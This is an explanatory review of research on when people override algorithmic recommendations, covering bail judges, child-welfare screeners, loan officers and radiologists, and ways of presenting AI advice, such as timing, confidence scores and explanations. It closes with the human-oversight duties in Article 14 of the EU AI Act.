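Random overrides do harm. Suppose the 200 defendants whom the algorithm would detain have a 40 per cent risk of misconduct, and the other 800 have a 15 per cent risk. A judge who releases 50 of the first group at random and detains 50 of the second keeps the same number of people in jail, but she adds 20 cases of misconduct and prevents 7 or 8. To avoid adding misconduct, she would have to release 50 people from the high-risk group who are no more dangerous than the 50 she detains from the low-risk group.

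The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues present suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to highly salient events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that in a sample of 62 judges, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants who had aggravating conditions or faced charges of violence against an adult. Those who underperformed it were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. If one in ten of the 62 judges outperformed the algorithm, that is only about six people, so their habits are weak evidence of what makes a good override.

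*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also casts doubt on how much private information most judges use. It reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If a judge's decisions depend mostly on cues that the court already records, an algorithm can use the same cues and weigh them better. But a judge who is usually predictable might have a good reason for the exceptions. The paper gives two, errors in the data and unusual facts about the case.

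### Randomly giving judges risk scores

Researchers can avoid the selective-labels problem by deciding at random which cases come with a risk score. The defendants in the two groups are then equally risky on average, so any difference in detention or misconduct must come from the scores or from chance. Researchers do not need to know what a detained defendant would have done if released. But this design compares judges who have a score with judges who don't, so it does not show how the algorithm would perform alone.

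*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* cites a large randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores defendants before trial. Giving judges its scores had little effect on whom they detained. *Man and machine* reports that judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. The two findings are compatible, because judges may often have made the same decision without the recommendation. If they would have done so in 68 of every 100 cases, for example, the recommendations increased agreement by only two cases.

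Recommendations can still matter in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. For example, judges who would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation. If only a tenth of all cases were marginal, the overall rate of leniency would rise by no more than 2 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a trial of the recommendations.

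Albright suggests that the recommendations influenced judges partly by reducing the blame they would face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended release. She may therefore follow the recommendation without believing that it tells her anything new about the defendant.

Elections also change judges' incentives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the fall in overrides did not reflect better use of the algorithm.

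### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault to study how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means opening an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each report a score from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely each child is to enter care and how likely they are to be reported again, and shows the worker the highest score for any child. If a child's score for entering care was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

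For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated these scores with the correct data so they could compare the score a worker saw with the one she should have seen. This avoids the selective-labels problem because they could identify a miscalculated score without knowing what later happened to the child. They still could not tell from this comparison whether the worker's decision was right, since a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction.

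Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed them a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had access to both the call and the family's records. If the tool treated a family with a long history as having none, a worker who opened the file could see the history.

But workers would have produced the same pattern without noticing any errors if they had relied mainly on their own judgement. Workers who never looked at the score, but investigated 70 per cent of high-risk families and 40 per cent of low-risk ones, would appear to follow correct high scores 70 per cent of the time and mistaken ones only 40 per cent of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they did not ignore it completely, but they may have given it only part of the weight. This would protect many families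 from the tool's errors, but not those whose cases also misled the worker.

The fault was also a fairly easy test of human oversight, because most of the scores were correct or nearly correct, and many of the errors involved facts that workers could look up. Looking up the facts would not reveal an error if the algorithm had drawn a bad conclusion from accurate records.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that a larger share of screened-in families received services after the tool's introduction. It concludes that workers and the tool together did better than either would have alone. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because it covers only families the workers chose to investigate and leaves out children in the cases they closed. The county also never left the decisions entirely to the tool, so there is no record of how the tool would have done alone.

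De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one consideration in these decisions. A worker may believe a high score and still close the case because an investigation of the same family has just ended. An auditor would count this as an override, even though she agrees with the prediction.

### Loan evaluators and an algorithm that contradicts itself

In lending, outcomes are missing for refused applications, because someone who never gets a loan cannot repay it or default. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants, and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. They compared the four resulting combinations with decisions by people alone and by the algorithm alone. The joint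 decisions were better than both, by amounts that differed across the four combinations.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that showing evaluators the factors behind an AI recommendation made their overrides more selective and more effective, but did not substantially increase how often they disagreed. A manager tracking only the override rate could therefore have missed the improvement. The experiment has a reputation for showing that scepticism improves decisions, and the article describes loan officers as making better decisions when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. But when asked how the study encouraged disagreement, Lu described showing evaluators these factors.

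Evaluators did best when they responded to what the researchers call the algorithm's *self-contradiction*, meaning that its stated reasons did not fit each other or the case. For instance, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with it, and to do so when it was wrong. General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement, but not to better results. Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

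According to ASU News, the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections of qualified applicants without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. Approval standards did not shift overall. Lu describes the fall in wrongful rejections as a gain in fairness, though this is different from treating men and women, or any other groups, equally. The fall is also harder to establish than the result on defaults, because a lender can see which approved borrowers default, but to count wrongful rejections it must either grant loans it would normally refuse or estimate whether those applicants would have repaid.

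*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators did not improve on the algorithm when they had only a large amount of information or only an explanation of the algorithm's decision. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the algorithm alone, and gender gaps shrank. The researchers believe this combination made evaluators rethink the application. Seeing a new detail could lead them to connect it with others they had overlooked, and some of those connections corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

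### Twenty-four loan officers and 18,490 loans

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied officers doing their ordinary jobs at a Chinese small-business lender, unlike the experiments above, in which researchers controlled what evaluators saw. An AI recommends whether to approve each application, along with an amount, interest rate and term. A randomly assigned officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

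Privacy rules prevented the company from keeping data on rejected applications, so the researchers compared the officer's terms with the AI's for each approved loan. The company told them that officers rarely refused loans the AI had approved, so most of the missing applications were ones that both had rejected, with no override to assess.

This avoids guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, but the researchers still had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. They assumed that with a different credit limit, borrowers would have drawn proportionally more or less money and been equally likely to default. Where the AI had rejected an application, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

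On these assumptions, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 on the AI's. The officers increased profit by an average of 0.2 per cent of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 per cent, but their overrides reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of loans.

Even the average gain may come partly from larger loans. The officers approved about 27 per cent more credit per loan than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates, but earned only about 9 per cent more. If the company could have lent the difference to other customers on the AI's terms, following the AI might have been more profitable.

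The study provides better evidence about which officers' decisions were good. The table converts the reported effects into percentage points of the amount lent.

| What the researchers looked for | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Information from the interview that is hard to put in a database, such as a family's willingness to help | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
| Personal ties, weak monitoring of the staff who bring in applications, or pressure to approve more loans | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
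| Signs of algorithm aversion or fatigue | −0.2 to −1.5 points |

The company's computers can process more than 20,000 variables, but an officer can also hear an applicant explain why she was involved in a lawsuit. Officers also overrode recommendations for reasons that had little to do with the borrower's prospects. Those who shared a hometown with a borrower contributed less, as did those who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Decisions were also worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers attribute to tiredness.

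Their evidence of algorithm aversion is less direct. It includes officers asking for data that the AI had already processed, which might be stubbornness or a sensible check. In Allegheny County, a worker would have had to check the data in the same way to discover that the tool was reading zeros.

In July 2024, the company began explicitly considering the quality of approved loans, such as their default rate, when evaluating officers. Afterwards, information from interviews improved decisions more and conflicts of interest did less harm, but the harm associated with fatigue and algorithm aversion increased. The change gave officers a reason to use what they knew, but it did not make them less tired or more willing to accept that the AI's recommendation might be better than their own judgement.

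### Randomly giving lenders the power to override

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the effect of making overrides easier at 428 businesses that sold goods on credit and used a machine's credit scores to set customers' limits. A randomly chosen half received a slider for adjusting the recommended limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others could still depart from the recommendation, but less easily. After the slider was introduced, lenders who had it increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 per cent more than those who did not.

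Because the researchers compared whole portfolios of loans between randomly chosen groups, they did not need to know what any refused customer would have done. Lenders with the slider saw larger improvements in how promptly customers paid and in their later credit scores. But this advantage appeared only for private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for firms with more information available to the machine.

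When several lenders were competing for the same customers, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their future sales rose more. These overrides would count as mistakes in a study that measured only credit risk. The lenders may have accepted the greater risk deliberately, since the machine predicted only late payment and they also wanted to sell goods.

### When a second reader settles the disagreement

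An override can also be a group decision. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles any disagreement. If such a programme adds AI, one radiologist who rejects the AI's advice may not have the final say. Suppose the AI flags 100 mammograms that a radiologist considers normal, and a consensus meeting recalls 30 of those women for tests. The radiologist has overridden the AI 100 times, but the programme has overridden it only 70 times.

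This arrangement resembles Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, in which a second person decides when the first disagrees with the AI. Unlike that second person, people at a consensus meeting can usually see what the AI and the first reader concluded, so their opinions are not independent. If they tend to defer to the AI or to a senior colleague, they may repeat an error that an independent reader would have caught.

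Selective labels are also a problem in screening. Women who are recalled have further tests, but a cancer in a woman who is not recalled may go undetected for years. Researchers can wait for such cancers to appear, as Goh and colleagues did with two years of follow-up, but this still misses slow-growing tumours. Comparing large, randomly chosen groups screened with and without AI would let researchers measure its effect without knowing whether each woman had cancer, just as randomising risk scores avoids the equivalent problem for defendants.

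### Why some overrides help and others do harm

These jobs differ in ways that affect whether a person can correct an AI and whether they have a reason to try.

| | What the person may know that the AI does not | Feedback | Workload | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | What a defendant says or does at the hearing | Only about released defendants | Often brief hearings | Public criticism and, for some judges, elections |
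| Child welfare | What the caller said, or that the tool's data are wrong | Mostly about investigated families | Hundreds of items of data per case | Supervisor's approval to depart from the highest scores |
| Small-business lending | What the applicant explains in an interview | Only about approved loans | Heaviest at peak hours | Targets and written reasons |
| Breast screening | Symptoms or earlier images, if the AI lacks them | Soon after a recall, otherwise late or never | Many normal images for each cancer | Shared with other readers |

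Private information is the most consistent feature of good overrides. It helped the loan officers in China, the lenders with little-known customers and probably the few successful bail judges. It also helped the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues when they had the patient's clinical history. But private information is not enough, since bail judges get information from seeing defendants that the algorithm lacks, and most of their overrides still did harm. A nervous manner or a shocking charge can feel informative to a judge even if it has little to do with whether the defendant will return to court.

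One-sided feedback makes such errors hard to unlearn. A judge may read in the newspaper that a man she released was dangerous, but she never finds out that a man she detained was harmless. If she adjusts to the mistakes she can see, she will become stricter over time, even if she was already too strict. Similarly, a loan officer sees which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Laboratory participants avoid this problem when researchers tell them the right answer after every case.

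Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was part of a bail reform, but it widened racial disparities in release and did not increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed a widening racial gap to judges overriding recommendations more often for low- and moderate-risk Black defendants, and to judges in whiter counties following the tool more closely. In Virginia, by contrast, judges limited a tool's harm by systematically departing from its advice, which would have lengthened young people's sentences.

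Some laboratory findings carry over to work. *Man and machine* cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made more accurate predictions with an algorithm's recommendations but still did considerably worse than the algorithm. The bail judges' overrides fit that pattern. But most experiments give participants a fixed set of facts and one goal, accuracy. A loan officer can ask another question before deciding, and may have a target to meet or a friend to help. Laboratory adoption rates leave out these influences, so they are a poor basis for predicting how often people in a particular workplace will override their AI, or for judging whether they should.

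## How advice is timed and presented

An organisation can change how people respond to an AI without changing the AI, by holding back the advice until people have judged the case themselves, attaching a confidence score or an explanation, or giving advice only in some cases. Each design has to be judged by how it affects people's use of both right and wrong advice, since it may only make them follow all advice less often. Most of the experiments below did not record people's initial judgements. Their figures for how often people followed wrong advice are not over-reliance rates, because they include cases where people would have made the same mistake alone.

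### Judging before or after seeing the advice

A radiologist who sees the AI's findings together with an X-ray may anchor on them and never form a view of her own. If she has to record her diagnosis first, she can compare the advice with it. But she may feel committed to her answer, and reopening a finished case takes effort.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two sequences in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. The radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with an AI that flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after making their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

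Those eight revised only about 5 per cent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and still disagreed with it on 11 per cent of findings at the end. They were right on 90 per cent of findings and the AI was right on 94 per cent, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

The radiologists who immediately saw the advice agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. The table gives their accuracy on the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

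| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is rough because the differences and the groups were small. The researchers also had no definitive diagnoses, so they counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

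Recording a diagnosis first did not take noticeably longer. But the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists marked it as present 67 per cent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 65 per cent if they recorded a diagnosis first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent.

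*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research. Judging before seeing the AI's advice reduces reliance on wrong advice, but experts who do so make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are. With the hybrid confirmation tree, nobody has to give up their own judgement, because a second person settles any conflict between the first person and the AI.

### Forced deliberation and extra time

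A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and having to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such devices. Their analysis covers 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds. The three devices had similar effects, so the table combines them. The second row is calculated from the others.

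| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to deliberate made them follow wrong advice about a quarter less often, but they also seem to have used right advice less, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. They also found the system more complex than people who saw the advice at once did. The more participants trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

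Forcing devices do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing devices failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

Extra time may help because people who start from the AI's answer tend to stop adjusting it once they reach something plausible, and they stop sooner when rushed. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw an AI's prediction with each case and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, with no option to move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction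 to create a mistake participants should have been able to spot.

Participants disagreed with these planted mistakes 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25, though the data are compatible with an improvement of anywhere from about 2 to 27 points. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. The AI was right in 21 of those cases, so extra time apparently did not make people reject more right advice. The AI was wrong in the other seven, and extra time cannot have helped participants catch many of those mistakes. It seems to have helped mainly where they already knew enough to notice that something was wrong.

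A second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving participants more time when the AI was more likely to be wrong. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another group had the same limits and could also see whether the confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the group that could see the confidence level was right 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for the other groups with AI and 61.8 per cent for people without AI.

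Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, including people without AI. The group with varying time limits but no labels agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent in groups with other time limits. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants underestimated the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

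### Stated confidence

An AI's confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated AI is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it states 80 per cent confidence.

To be useful, a confidence score has to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An AI that is right in 85 per cent of cases and states 85 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help people choose which advice to reject.

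People can also misread a well-calibrated confidence score. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question with a calibrated confidence of 80 per cent and contradicts a doctor who is justifiably 90 per cent sure. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the AI a 31 per cent chance of being right. A doctor who reads the 80 per cent as the AI's chance of being right in this conflict will switch to its answer when she should keep her own.

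A score can also be calibrated across all patients but too high for some of them. If two-thirds of the patients given a score of 80 per cent are adults, the AI could be right about 90 per cent of the adults and only 60 per cent of the children.

How software displays a score can matter as much as the score itself. Fogliato and colleagues' AI showed its confidence in every finding, and put a red triangle beside those at 60 per cent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray marked findings as present 48 per cent of the time when the AI's confidence was 60 to 65 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was 55 to 59 per cent. Among radiologists who judged the X-ray before seeing the AI's findings, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent. The AI's evidence was nearly the same on both sides of the cut-off, so the triangle explains most of the difference.

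Buçinca and colleagues showed one group a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, along with the usual explanation. This group did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can reduce both kinds of error if it makes the answer easier to check. If an AI claims that 8,633 is not prime, working this out by hand takes several minutes, but anyone can check the explanation "89 × 97" in seconds. If the explanation is instead that the number "has features typical of non-primes", the reader has no quick way to check it and can only judge whether it sounds convincing.

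*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, that support this distinction. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Mishra and colleagues also tested explanations in their used-car experiment, where the AI's overall recommendation was correct 75 per cent of the time. Participants who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for those who did not. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

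Over the 16 cars each person judged, that is about 0.6 more right answers when the AI was right and 0.1 fewer when it was wrong. The explanations therefore helped in much the same way as visible agreement between the AI's assessments, by persuading people to follow a fairly good AI more often. Used-car prices are also hard to check from an explanation, because a buyer who knows that a car has high mileage may still not know how much cheaper it should be.

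### Different support for different tasks

Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with probabilities on two kinds of problem. In their experiment with 27 students, described earlier, explanations of the AI's answers to visual puzzles raised confidence but not accuracy. In the conflicts, the students' accuracy stayed at 34 per cent after the explanation when the AI was wrong, and went from 65 to 62 per cent when it was right.

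The researchers then gave 100 other students ten difficult visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI, or the probability it gave each possible answer. Another 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was again right on six, and its answer came alone or with its own explanation, a human expert's explanation, or probabilities.

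In the table, correcting a wrong answer means rejecting it and choosing the right one.

| Task and support | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
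| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students without AI were right on 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and every form of support at least doubled that. But the differences between the forms of support were not statistically significant, so the advantage of probabilities over explanations is only suggestive.

The logic result is much stronger. The AI's explanations improved both rates, so the students were not simply following the AI more often. Students who saw the explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent, though they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The experiment had no group without AI, so it does not show how well the students could have done alone.

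Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems, whereas students checking a visual puzzle have to translate them back into shapes. The explanations also differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the answer it selected as best. For the logic questions, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four possible answers. These comments may have helped students see when another answer was stronger.

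Differences in the probabilities may also explain why they helped so little with the logic questions. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, while the puzzle model tended to spread its probabilities across several answers. Neither model's probabilities were calibrated. The study supports testing explanations and probabilities on the task in question. It doesn't establish a general rule that explanations suit verbal tasks and probabilities suit visual ones, because the tasks, models and explanations all changed together and each group had only 20 students.

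The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if the AI had decided some puzzles by itself. The AI's answer would have stood whenever its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next most likely answer, and the student's answer would have stood otherwise. For every ten puzzles, this rule would have gained about 1.2 right answers by preventing students from rejecting good advice, and lost about 0.3 by preventing them from correcting bad advice. The researchers applied it to existing answers from 20 students and did not test it on anyone new.

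### Reasons without a recommendation

Some designs leave out the recommendation or give reasons against it. *From Evidence to Decision* describes one called *evaluative AI*, which helps a person weigh evidence for and against the options instead of asking them to accept or reject a recommendation. For the man with the swollen leg, it might list his recent plaster cast as evidence for a clot and the redness of his skin as evidence for an infection. The doctor would have no recommendation to anchor on, and she could notice if the list left out something she knew.

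An argument for the opposite answer could have a similar effect, but only if it is more convincing when the AI's advice is wrong. A language model can argue fluently against almost anything. If its objections are equally convincing against right and wrong advice, people will reject more of both, as they did after the general warning described earlier.

Leaving out the recommendation can also give people fewer right answers than they would get by following it. Suppose the person in the 1,000-case example improves from 700 to 780 right answers when given evidence alone, but would have got 850 right by following the AI's recommendations. According to *AI Watchdog*, one experiment found that partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions.

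There is little direct evidence on these designs. The closest comes from Srivastava and colleagues' spacecraft experiments, where seeing the AI's background information made participants rely less on its wrong advice. However, the AI in those experiments still made a recommendation.

### Advice on selected cases

An AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example is right in 120 of the 200 hardest cases and 730 of the other 800, while the person is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups. If she always follows the AI, she gets 850 cases right. If it gives no advice on the 200 hardest cases, she gets 140 of those right by herself and 870 right overall. She avoids 56 mistakes that the AI would have caused but makes 36 that it would have prevented.

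This works only if the AI can recognise the hard cases and people understand what it means when the AI gives no advice. A radiographer who sees no mark on an X-ray needs to know whether the software found nothing or withheld its result. If she assumes that no mark means no problem, the design could cause errors of omission. The attention signals in the chess experiment avoided this ambiguity by marking the moments that needed thought, without recommending a move.

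An AI's silence on some decisions can also change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either every decision or only some. The researchers chose at random which decisions the AI gave no advice on, so the advice was no better in one group than in the other.

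Selective advice increased acceptance among people who considered themselves financial experts but tended to reduce it among those who did not. The self-rated experts also became less willing to accept constant advice as the experiment went on, and selective advice lessened this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. When the AI is silent, people who feel competent are spared some of that effort, while people who feel unsure lose help they wanted.

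The advice in this experiment was always appropriate, so every rejection was a mistake and over-reliance could not occur. Self-rated experts who received selective advice may have become better at judging advice or just more willing to take it. Researchers would have to include some wrong advice to find out which happened.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, lending and recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

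- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

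The ability to disregard output is the easiest of these to provide, but people may not use it well. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study were free to reject every suggestion. Even those who had to click to see the suggestion, wait for it, or give their own answer first still followed the AI in nearly half the cases where it was wrong. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people given ten seconds per case were as free to override the AI as those given 25, but had less time to find a reason to.

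Awareness of automation bias may not change much either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, tested several ways of influencing radiologists' attitudes before they used an AI and found no significant difference between the groups. Vicente and Matute's warnings probably helped, but the AI's answers in their task were easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is closer to Article 14's demand that overseers understand the system's limits.

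Giving people background information about the AI, as Srivastava and colleagues did, is the most promising design for helping an overseer notice that a system is malfunctioning, because it helped people recognise the conditions in which the AI failed. The experiments by Fogliato, Buçinca, Rastogi, Cohen, Mishra and their colleagues measured decisions but not situational awareness, so they cannot show whether any of their designs would help an overseer notice a malfunction.

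Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A provider that only made overseers more wary of advice could therefore increase their total mistakes, as the general warning did in the 1,000-case example. The provider would not discover this unless it tested overseers with correct advice as well as incorrect advice.
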